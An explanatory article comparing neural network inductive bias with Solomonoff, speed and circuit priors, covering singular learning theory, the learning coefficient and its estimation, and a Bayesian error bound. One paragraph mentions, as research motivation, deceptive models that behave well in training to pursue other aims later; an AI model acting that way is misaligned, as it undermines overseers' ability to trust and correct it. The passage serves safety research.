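# Does neural network training behave like a Solomonoff prior or a speed prior?

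## What are the Solomonoff prior and the speed prior, and why compare neural networks with them?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in a direction that reduces the error on the examples. A network generalises if it also gives good answers on inputs outside the examples. Large networks often generalise, which is hard to explain because they can match their examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which give useless answers on other inputs.

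One family of explanations comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the programs that produce it. On one view, training favours functions that short programs can compute, as the Solomonoff prior does. On a rival view, training also penalises the amount of computation a function needs, as the speed prior does. Both priors are older than modern deep learning and were designed to predict sequences of bits, so it isn't obvious what it means to compare a neural network with them.

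### Many functions fit the same data

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn Boolean functions of seven bits. There are 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38). The network is trained on the correct outputs for 64 inputs and has to predict the other 64. Of all the functions, 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) agree with every training example.

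A learner that picked one of these fitting functions uniformly at random would do no better than a coin toss on unseen inputs, because half of the functions output 1 on any such input and half output 0. The trained networks did far better than that when the target function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. The architecture does not rule out the functions that generalise badly. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, point to an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks took not much longer to memorise randomly labelled photographs than to learn correctly labelled ones.

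A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the same data. Every learner needs one. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) states the standard lesson that assumptions which make learning succeed in some circumstances make it fail in others. The open question is therefore which bias neural networks have.

To make this question precise, we need the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network then computes. It typically sends many settings to one function. Take a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, which outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. A whole region of its weight space maps to the function AND. That region includes w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1, b = −1.5, the same three numbers doubled, and w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1.2, b = −1.7.

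If we draw the weights at random, for instance from the bell curve that practitioners use to initialise a network, the probability P(f) that the network computes a function f is the share of draws that land in f's region. These probabilities form the prior over functions, which is the probability distribution before any data arrive. If some regions are vastly larger than others, the network is strongly biased towards the functions with larger regions before training starts.

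### Weighting programs by length

The Solomonoff prior is defined using a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, where a program is a string of bits. For a given universal machine, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so nearly all long strings have no short program. Choosing a different universal machine changes K by at most a constant, though the constant can matter for small objects.

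We can apply this scheme to functions by writing them as strings. A Boolean function of seven bits has 128 outputs, one for each possible input. Listing them in a fixed order gives a 128-bit string, which has a Kolmogorov complexity like any other string.

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to base prediction on all the programs that could have produced the data. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, write the resulting prior for a finite string z as

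M(z) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with z, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program enters the sum only if the machine has read exactly p, and no further bits, when it writes the last bit of z. This stops the sum from counting the same program again with irrelevant bits attached.

The factor 2^(−ℓ) is the probability that the first ℓ tosses of a fair coin spell out a particular program of length ℓ. For a 100-bit program, this is 2^(−100). M(z) is therefore the probability that the universal machine, run on random bits, prints something that starts with z. After seeing z, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(z1)/M(z), where z1 is z with a 1 added at the end. Only programs that agree with the data count towards this prediction, and the short ones carry most of the weight. For the closely related prior over programs that halt,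 Levin's coding theorem makes this precise by showing that an object's total weight is 2^(−K) up to a constant factor, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the object.

The preference for short programs does not need an explicit penalty on length. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) gives equal probability to every bit string of some large fixed length T. A program that needs 100 bits leaves the other T − 100 free, so roughly 2^(T−100) strings behave identically. For a program that needs 130 bits, the number is roughly 2^(T−130). Dividing by the total, 2^T, recovers the weights 2^(−100) and 2^(−130). The shorter program is more probable because more strings encode it, just as a whole region of weight space computed AND in the neuron example.

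The Solomonoff prior does not take running time into account. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) stress that Kolmogorov complexity does not limit how long the shortest program may run, and that no algorithm can compute it in general. They conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone is an inadequate foundation for a theory of efficient learning, which also needs descriptions with a time limit.

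### Charging for time

In *The Speed Prior*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2002) makes a related objection, that M assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative rests on a postulate from his earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, that the total probability of everything that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Doubling t should therefore halve that probability.

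The definition uses a procedure that runs all programs in phases. Phase i runs every program of length ℓ, for ℓ up to i, for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the weight:

S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the inner sum runs over the programs that produce x in phase i.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant that is easier to read:

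S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to produce x. This is the Solomonoff sum with each term divided by running time. In bits, a program costs ℓ + log₂ t, a quantity that goes back to Leonid Levin. One extra bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the time.

The two versions look alike but trade program length against running time differently. Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's original equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2^(−2ℓ)/t, so it penalizes length twice. Schmidhuber's coin-tossing procedure for sampling from his prior shows why. The procedure tosses a coin until it comes up heads, and if that takes i tosses, it sets a time limit of 2^i steps. It then starts the machine, and whenever the machine needs another bit of program, it tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the remaining time. A long program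 is therefore penalized once because each of its bits has to come up right, and again because each bit halves the remaining time, so the program can finish only if the initial limit is very large, which is unlikely.

Both versions satisfy the condition behind the postulate, and in both the fastest programs that explain a sequence come to dominate as the sequence grows. Both also predict well under the right conditions. If some program generates a sequence deterministically in polynomial time, a predictor using Filan and colleagues' variant makes at most a logarithmic number of errors on it when the loss function penalises errors. Unlike M, both versions are computable, but they are hardly practical because the known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. From here on, an unqualified "speed prior" means the form 2^(−length)/time.

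### Charging for circuits

A third prior, the circuit prior, uses circuits instead of programs and favours functions that small circuits compute. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations, or gates, that the input passes through once, without loops. A program can repeat an operation a million times by adding a counter of about 20 bits, but a circuit needs a million copies of the operation unless there is a shortcut.

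Kaarel Hänni sketches a method of induction over Boolean circuits in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes*, a comment on Bushnaq, Hänni and Vaintrob's 2024 discussion, *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*. The method uses a prior that gives larger circuits lower probability, assumes that one circuit drawn from it produced all the outputs, seen and unseen, and then conditions on the outputs seen so far. In the discussion, Hänni prefers circuits to programs as the standard of comparison because networks already resemble circuits. A function can easily have a small program but no small circuit, because the small program may run for a long time.

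The circuit prior and the speed prior both penalise computation, but the circuit prior does so far more heavily. Under the speed prior, running a program for a million steps adds a penalty of about 20 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a million. Under a circuit prior that weights each circuit by 2 to the minus the length of its description, a million gates add well over a million bits, because the description has to list every gate. Anyone who argues that networks penalise computation therefore has to say which rate they mean.

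### Two programs compared

Suppose two programs fit the same training data but disagree on new inputs. Program A is 100 bits long and takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion. Program B is 130 bits long and takes 2^5 steps, or 32, after the machine has loaded it.

| | Program A | Program B | Which gets more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 bits | 130 bits | |
| Running time | 2^40 steps | 2^5 steps | |
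| Solomonoff prior, 2^(−ℓ) | 2^(−100) | 2^(−130) | A, by 2^30 to 1 |
| Speed prior, 2^(−ℓ)/t | 2^(−140) | 2^(−135) | B, by 2^5 (32) to 1 |
| Schmidhuber's original, 2^(−2ℓ)/t | 2^(−240) | 2^(−265) | A, by 2^25 to 1 |

B is 30 bits longer than A but runs 2^35 times faster. The Solomonoff prior depends only on length, so it favours A by 2^30, or about a billion to one. The speed prior here also divides by runtime, so it favours B by 2^5. Schmidhuber's original speed prior penalises length twice, so it favours A by roughly 33 million to one, and B would have to be more than 2^60 times faster than A to win. The claim that training behaves like a speed prior is therefore incomplete without a stated trade-off between bits and steps.

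A circuit prior would favor B by an enormous margin, provided that A's function has no circuit much smaller than the trillion or so gates it takes to write out each of A's steps. This condition is needed because a function computed by a slow program may also be computed by a faster one.

### Why bring in neural networks?

Program priors are attractive mainly because they guarantee a limit on prediction error. Bushnaq considers a learner that uses Bayes' rule over programs to predict labels for a stream of inputs. Its total expected error, in bits, stays below the length of the shortest program for the process that generates the labels, plus any randomness in that process. This guarantee holds wherever the inputs come from. The standard results of singular learning theory, the main mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in networks, assume that all inputs are drawn independently from one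 distribution. They therefore do not cover a network that learns to classify animals in outdoor photographs and is later given indoor ones. If learning with a network were close enough to learning with programs, the stronger guarantee might apply to networks too.

Neural networks also resemble universal machines in structure, since an architecture turns weight settings into functions much as a universal machine turns bit strings into behaviour. In the 2024 discussion, Bushnaq suggests that simple functions have exponentially more weight settings, just as simple hypotheses have exponentially more programs. He warns that this is oversimplified, and the structural likeness alone does not establish it. Polynomials have adjustable parameters too, but Bushnaq doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials acts much like one over programs.

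A more basic objection is that none of the three priors literally applies to training. An ordinary feedforward network, in which the input passes once through a fixed series of layers, performs the same number of operations whatever its weights are, and training does not search over programs of varying length or circuits of varying size. The objection is correct about the mechanism, but we can still compare two distributions over the same set of functions. The first is P(f), the share of random weight settings that compute f. The second assigns each f the total prior weight of all the programs, or all the circuits, that compute it. These distributions may agree or disagree regardless of the mechanisms that produce them.

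Recent mathematics has not settled which prior is the right comparison. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects the smallest weight norm (the overall size of the weights) that can do a job with program length. It also cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that connects the weight norm with the size of binary circuits. Theorems therefore support both comparisons, and what they imply for a given network depends on the details of each set-up.

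AI safety researchers care about the answer because some of them argue that a deceptive model, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later, could have a short description but would need extra computation to run. If they are right, a bias towards short programs makes such models more likely than a bias that also penalises computation.

### Random weights, Bayesian learning and gradient descent

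People who say that neural networks "have a simplicity prior" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

They may mean that random weights favour simple functions. This is a claim about P(f) and doesn't involve training. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested it on a small network by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function appeared.

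They may mean that Bayesian learning favours simple functions. Bayesian learning starts from a probability distribution over all weight settings and updates it by Bayes' rule. When the labels are exact and only a perfect fit counts, functions that contradict an example drop to zero probability and the rest keep their relative probabilities. If P(f) is a thousand times higher for one fitting function than for another, that function is still a thousand times more probable after the update. When the network outputs probabilities, weight settings that almost fit also count, and the result depends on how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance for error shrinks. Singular learning theory measures this rate with a number called the learning coefficient.

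Or they may mean that gradient descent favours simple functions, which is the claim that bears on real networks. Gradient descent starts at one random setting of the weights and changes it step by step, rather than holding a distribution over weights. Training may therefore never reach a function, even one that occupies a large region of weight space. For this reason, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the study of seven-bit functions, use a separate symbol, P_SGD(f|S), for the probability, over random starting points, that training on the examples S ends at f. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual variety, which estimates each step from a few examples at a time.

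Researchers disagree about how close P_SGD(f|S) comes to the Bayesian probability. Mingard and colleagues cite a careful comparison across many data sets and architectures that found the two roughly equal. Hänni regards them as the results of completely different learning algorithms, because gradient descent only searches near its current position. In the same 2024 discussion, Dmitry Vaintrob gives the example of parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. A very short program computes parity, but gradient descent can fail to find the efficient solution that the Bayesian prior prefers.

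## What does singular learning theory say Bayesian learning prefers?

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a formula for how weight settings that almost fit the data affect Bayesian learning. Among solutions that fit equally well, Bayesian learning comes to favour those surrounded by the largest volume of weights that fit nearly as well. The learning coefficient, λ, measures this volume and is lower when the volume is larger.

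### Why counting parameters fails

Classical statistics penalises a model for its number of parameters. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the size of the penalty with a volume argument. After n independent examples, a Bayesian learner has narrowed a model's d parameters to a ball of radius about 1/√n. The ball's share of the original volume is about n^(−d/2), and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that share, or (d/2) log n. Each parameter therefore adds ½ log n. Statisticians use this penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models.

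The argument requires that different parameter settings give different predictions and that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. It is positive definite when moving the parameters in any direction changes the predictions at a non-zero rate. A model that meets both conditions is called regular, and any other model is called singular.

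Neural networks are singular, as an example with one hidden neuron shows. The network is f(x) = a·tanh(bx), where a is the output weight and tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero. If the correct output is always 0, the network is right whenever a or b is 0, whatever the value of the other. The perfect settings therefore form a cross in the plane of a and b, rather than the single point assumed in the classical argument. Along the line a = 0, changing b has no effect on the output, so the Fisher matrix has a row of zeros and no amount of data can determine b.

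Likewise, in a large network, if a hidden neuron's output weights are all zero, all its input weights can take any values without changing the function. This freedom to change weights with little or no change to the function is called degeneracy.

### Defining λ through volume

Let L(w) be the loss of the weight setting w, averaged over the whole distribution of inputs. For a network that outputs probabilities, the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct output. Let V(ε) be the fraction of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best. Watanabe showed that as ε shrinks,

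V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m = 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves. The definition does not mention programs, so whether a low λ goes with a short program is a separate question.

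In a regular model with d parameters, the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the best point. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1.

The loss w₁² + w₂² is the regular case with d = 2. The settings with loss at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.

The loss w₁²w₂² also has two parameters, but it is zero along both axes. Up to a constant factor, it approximates the loss of the one-neuron network near the centre of its cross, because tanh(bx) is close to bx when b is small. The settings with loss at most ε satisfy |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε and form thin strips along the axes. At distance r from the centre, a strip extends √ε/r to each side of its axis, so the strips widen towards the crossing. Adding up these widths over the square from −1 to 1 shows that the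 strips fill a fraction √ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) of the square. The exponent of ε is 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and the single logarithm means m = 2.

| Tolerance ε | Share of the square within ε, for w₁² + w₂² | The same for w₁²w₂² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% | 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% | 10,000 |

Both losses have two parameters, yet at the smallest tolerance the degenerate one has about 10,000 times as many near-perfect settings.

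Higher powers lower λ further. Lau and colleagues give the example w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ = 1/4. In a product of even powers, a weight raised to the power 2k contributes the candidate 1/(2k). The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of weights that tie for it. The loss of a real network is not a simple product, but by a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, a change of coordinates can turn it into one near any perfect solution. After correcting for how the change stretches volume, mathematicians can find λ the same way. Finding the coordinates is very hard except in small models.

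### Which degeneracy makes a difference

λ depends on the function to be learned as well as on the network. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, gives a small example, a network with two weights that computes b·aʳ·xʳ for a fixed power r of at least 2. If the target is a non-zero multiple of xʳ, the perfect settings form smooth curves and λ = 1/2. If the target is the zero function, λ = 1/(2r), which is 1/4 when r = 2. The zero function has more room around it than any other function this network can compute.

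Some degeneracy is common to nearly all solutions and so favours none of them. An attention head, the part of a language model that sets how much each word draws on the others, contains two weight matrices that affect the output only through their product. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and adjusting the other to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for matrices of size d by k. If both have full rank and the inputs are varied enough to reveal any change in the product, λ = (2dk − k²)/2. With d = 512 and k = 64, the two matrices have 65,536 weights and λ is 30,720, compared with 32,768 for a regular model of that size, a reduction of about 6% that is the same for every full-rank solution.

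Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. This creates a separate copy of the solution elsewhere in weight space but adds no room around either copy. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that finite symmetries like this multiply the volume by a constant and do not change λ.

For the polynomial networks covered by Graziani's general result, λ at a typical solution is half the number of parameters left after removing the architecture's symmetries. λ is lower where the map from weights to functions loses rank, meaning that some change of the weights beyond these symmetries has no first-order effect on the function. λ can therefore separate solutions in Bayesian learning only when some are more degenerate than others, for example because they have unused neurons.

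### The free energy formula

The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bayesian model gives to n training examples, averaged over all weight settings according to the prior. Watanabe's theorem says that for large n,

Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where w₀ is a best weight setting and Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples.

The term n·Lₙ(w₀) is the total loss of the best weights on the data. It grows in proportion to n, so with enough data it outweighs the other terms.

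The two middle terms arise because the learner doesn't know the best weights in advance, and they follow from the volume formula. With n examples, a learner can detect an excess loss of about 1/n, so the weights that stay plausible are roughly those whose loss is within ε = 1/n of the best. Their share of the volume is about c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this share is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log c. The multiplicity m has little effect in practice because log log n grows so slowly that it is only 2.6 for a million examples.

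The bounded term, which stays within fixed limits as n grows, includes the constant c, random variation between data sets and the exact shape of the prior, provided the prior gives the best weights a positive density. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the classical penalty.

The formula also applies to the neighbourhood of a single solution, with that neighbourhood's own λ, called the local learning coefficient (LLC). Bayesian learning gives each neighbourhood a probability proportional to e^(−F). If two neighbourhoods have the same loss but LLCs of 5 and 20, the odds in favour of the first are about n^15, up to a constant factor. With 1,000 examples, that is about 10^45 to 1. Watanabe calls this preference internal model selection, a term that *Patterning* (2026) also uses.

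The posterior can favor a solution with a low λ even if it fits worse. Suppose solution A has λ = 5 and solution B has λ = 20, but A's loss is higher by 0.01 per example. Ignoring the bounded terms and taking m = 1 for both, A's worse fit raises its free energy by 0.01n relative to B's, and its smaller λ lowers it by 15 log n.

| Examples, n | A's extra loss, 0.01n | A's saving, 15 log n | Favoured solution |
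|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 104 | A, by a factor of e^94 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 128 | A, by e^78 |
| 14,360 | 144 | 144 | Neither |
| 20,000 | 200 | 149 | B, by e^51 |

The preference switches from A to B at about 14,000 examples. The change is abrupt because one solution has almost all the probability on either side of that point. The bounded terms can move the switch but not remove it. If they differed by 5 in favour of A, the switch would come about 560 examples later.

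λ also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. Its expected error on new data, above the unavoidable minimum, is about λ/n. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, uses this to compare two ways of training a network with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden tanh neurons and 100 outputs, when the data are pure noise around zero. If the first layer is random and fixed, the model is regular with a million trainable weights, and the error is about 500,000/n. Training both layers doubles the number of weights but lowers the error to at most about 13,737/n, because the model is now singular. The zero function is an extreme case since every hidden neuron is redundant, but it shows how little the number of weights can matter.

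### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Nobody can compute the volume around a solution of a large network directly. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by disturbing the trained weights w* and measuring how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over samples near w* − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The samples come from a version of the Bayesian distribution that is flattened by β and has an extra term to keep them close to w*. The case of a single weight with loss w² shows why the formula works. The samples then have density proportional to e^(−nβw²), so the average of w² is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct λ for one regular parameter. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the estimate.

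Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. The sampler starts at w*. Each step combines a small move that reduces the loss on a random batch of examples, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. They discard the early steps, when the loss is still rising to its steady level, and average the loss over the rest.

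They tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear functions between them, because the exact λ of these networks is known. The estimates followed the theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. For a network with about 1.9 million weights trained to recognise handwritten digits, the estimate was only about 1,000. They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. The true λ of ResNet18 is unknown, so these estimates can only be used to compare its training runs.

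The test on linear networks was weaker than it looks because, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local*, it compared the estimate at a randomly generated solution with the lowest λ of any perfect solution, which is only a lower bound on the correct value. They built linear networks whose local λ is known exactly at the chosen solution and tried five samplers. Every sampler could be accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was near zero. SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, which matter most to the theory. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, did best overall, though its estimates were too high at typical solutions.

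No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual proofs rely on conditions that deep linear networks violate. They also found that SGLD can return plausible but wrong values without any warning sign. The estimates also depend heavily on the sampler's settings. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), a carefully tuned estimate for a small network was 116.7 ± 2.2, while settings carried over from another model gave 157 ± 57. For a single unused neuron, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true λ. The LLC is therefore most trustworthy for comparing similar networks, or stages of one training run, under the same well-tuned sampler. For a large nonlinear network, there is no exact result to check an absolute value against.

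### Exact values and bounds

Exact values of λ are known for a limited set of models. Miki Aoyagi's 2024 formula gives λ for deep linear networks of any depth. Lau and colleagues applied it to randomly drawn networks and found that λ tends to fall as depth increases, even though the number of weights grows. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends the exact results to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

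Watanabe quotes an exact formula for λ in tanh networks with one input, one output and H hidden neurons that learn the zero function. For one neuron, λ = 1/2, which agrees with the cross example above. For 100 neurons, which have 200 weights, λ = 5, whereas a regular model with as many weights would have λ = 100.

Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present the first algorithm that always finds the exact local λ when a model has two parameters and its loss behaves like a polynomial. They applied it to polynomial networks that use the same weights in every layer and found that adding layers can lower λ.

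For larger nonlinear networks, most known results are upper bounds on the local learning coefficient. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives one for networks with a single hidden layer and a wide range of smooth activation functions. The bound equals the known exact values when there is one input, but it can be too high with two or more, as it is for some linear networks.

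### What the theorem assumes

The standard theorem requires independent examples from a single distribution. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe extending it to other kinds of data as an open research direction. The value of λ also depends on the distribution, because a weight that can change without affecting the output on one set of inputs may affect it on another.

The theorem also describes a fixed network as n grows, whereas large networks often have more weights than training examples. The bounded term stays bounded as n grows, but the theorem does not give its size for a given network. If two solutions fit equally well and their λ differs by 1, their λ terms differ by about 14 at a million examples, and an opposite difference of 14 in the bounded terms would cancel this. At realistic sample sizes, the constant c, which λ does not include, could therefore determine which solution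 is more probable.

One condition on the model is that the loss is analytic in the weights, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU breaks this condition as usually stated because it has a corner at zero, though Lau and colleagues stress that such conditions are sufficient and not always necessary. Another condition is that the best weight settings all make the same predictions on the input distribution. This holds if some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the theory's conditions are for real data.

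If all the best settings agree on inputs from the training distribution, as that last condition requires, the preference for low λ can only favor some ways of producing the same outputs there over others. This can still matter because, as Levine points out, two mechanisms that agree on the training distribution may disagree elsewhere. When functions differ on the training distribution, Bayesian learning trades λ off against the loss, as in the example of A and B, and with enough data it favors the function that fits better.

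The theorem is about Bayesian learning, so showing that gradient descent favours low λ requires separate evidence. Researchers can estimate the LLC at a solution that gradient descent found, but a low value there does not show such a preference.

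## Can learning with a neural network be written as a bounded form of Solomonoff induction?

The free energy formula assumes that all examples come independently from one distribution and contains no reference to programs. Lucius Bushnaq's work addresses both points by comparing Bayesian learning in networks with Solomonoff induction, which predicts by applying Bayes' rule to the Solomonoff prior.

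In the 2024 discussion with Hänni and Vaintrob, Bushnaq argued that because weight settings resemble programs, Bayesian learning over a suitable network's weights resembles Solomonoff induction with limited resources. Gradient descent would then approximate that Bayesian learning with less compute. The mathematics he published in September 2025 covers only the Bayesian part. He proved a bound on the error of a network that learns by Bayes' rule, but the two statements that would tie this bound to program length are still conjectures.

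### Free bits

A uniform prior over bit strings of a fixed length favours short programs because they leave more bits free. For example, a machine might read ten-bit strings as rules for predicting labels of 0 or 1. If a string starts with 110, the machine always predicts 1 and ignores the other seven bits. One string in eight starts this way, so the rule has probability 1/8. The same counting also limits the learner's error.

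Suppose every label is 1. The strings that start with 110 predict this with certainty and hold 1/8 of the prior, so the learner gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 1/8. Its total error in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, so the error is at most 3 bits, the length of the rule, however many labels arrive.

The argument depends on a program being able to stop reading, so that the leftover bits don't affect the result. This is easy to arrange for a machine that reads strings but much harder for a network.

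### Limits on time and memory

A network can do only a limited amount of computation, so Bushnaq compares it with a bounded universal machine, which has a fixed amount of memory and halts after a fixed number of steps. These limits weaken the guarantee, because the process that generates the labels may need more time or memory than the machine has. The learner still does nearly as well as the best predictor that fits within the limits, since for any such program p, the learner's total error is at most the length of p plus p's own total error.

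This is useful only if a good predictor exists that needs only a practical amount of computation. Bushnaq says that real problems often have such a predictor, but that he does not know why.

The choice of machine still matters little. One bounded machine can simulate another with time limit t if it has proportionally more memory and a time limit of about t log t. The learner's guarantee then worsens only by the length of the simulator.

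This prior excludes programs that exceed the time limit but doesn't penalize slower programs within it, whereas a speed prior halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles. Take the two programs compared earlier, A with 100 bits and 2^40 steps, and B with 130 bits and 2^5 steps. If the machine allows 2^41 steps, both can finish and A keeps its full advantage of 2^30 to 1. If it allows 2^30 steps, A cannot finish and is excluded. If Bushnaq's argument succeeded completely, network learning would therefore resemble a Solomonoff prior with a limit on computation.

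### The same bound for networks

The network version replaces strings with weight settings. Given an input x and weights w, the network assigns each label y a probability f(y|x, w). The learner starts with a uniform prior over a large box in weight space and updates it by Bayes' rule after every label.

Choose any weight setting w* and any tolerance ε. Some settings give almost the same predictions as w*, in the sense that on every possible input their log₂-probabilities for both labels are within ε of those of w*. If these settings fill a fraction v of the box, then

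C(w*, ε) = −log₂ v.

If one setting in 1,024 matches w*, C is 10 bits. C takes over the role that program length had for the machine.

The derivation starts from the probability that the learner gives to all N labels together. Under Bayes' rule, the product of its successive predictions equals

the average over the box of f(y₁|x₁, w) × … × f(y_N|x_N, w),

and the learner's total error is −log₂ of this average.

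We now drop every setting that does not match w*. The products are never negative, so dropping some can only lower the average and raise the error we calculate from it.

For each setting that remains, every factor is at least 2^(−ε) times the corresponding factor for w*. The product of N factors is therefore at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives to the labels. Since the remaining settings fill a fraction 2^(−C) of the box, the average is at least

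2^(−C) × 2^(−Nε) × the probability that w* gives to the labels.

Taking −log₂ turns the product into a sum:

total error of the learner ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + total error of w*.

This holds for every w* and every ε, so we can choose the pair that gives the tightest limit. The best-fitting weights are not always the best choice of w*, because weights that fit slightly worse may have a much lower C.

To see how large the terms are, suppose a model with one weight w predicts label 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w lies between −10 and 10. Changing w by δ changes the log₂-probabilities by at most 1.44δ. With ε = 0.01, every weight within about 0.0069 of w* therefore matches its predictions to within 0.01 bits per label. These weights fill about 1/1,443 of the range, so C is at most 10.5 bits. After 100 labels, Nε is 1 bit, and the learner has lost at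 most 11.5 bits more than if it had used w* from the start.

The table gives this limit on the extra error, C + Nε, in bits.

| Labels, N | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 13.9 |
| 1,000 | 107.2 | 20.5 | 14.8 |

With more labels, a smaller tolerance gives a better limit, because specifying the weight more precisely adds a few bits once, while a mismatch adds to the total on every label. Adding a million weights that never affect the output would leave all these figures unchanged because, like the free bits, those weights add nothing to the total.

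### Inputs from anywhere

The derivation doesn't depend on where the inputs come from. The settings that count towards C must agree with w* on every possible input, so the limit holds even if an opponent chooses the inputs or their distribution changes halfway. It therefore covers the classifier that learns from outdoor photographs of animals and is later given indoor ones.

The guarantee limits the running total only for a learner that sees the correct label after each prediction and keeps updating. If C is 200 bits and the outdoor photographs do not determine the indoor rule, the learner may lose many of those bits on the first indoor photographs. The guarantee does not cover a network that stops learning after the outdoor phase, which could repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

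C resembles −log₂ V(ε), the quantity behind the learning coefficient λ, but is stricter. V(ε) depends only on the average loss over the training distribution, whereas C counts only settings that stay within ε of w* on every input. Suppose ten weights affect only indoor photographs, and each must lie within a particular sixteenth of its range to match w* on those photographs. These weights add 40 bits to C, but they add nothing to −log₂ V(ε) if all the training photographs are outdoor.

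When w* reproduces the true label probabilities, every setting that matches it to within ε on all inputs also has an average loss within ε of the best, so C is at least −log₂ V(ε). Bushnaq suggests the opposite, that C would presumably tend to be the smaller of the two.

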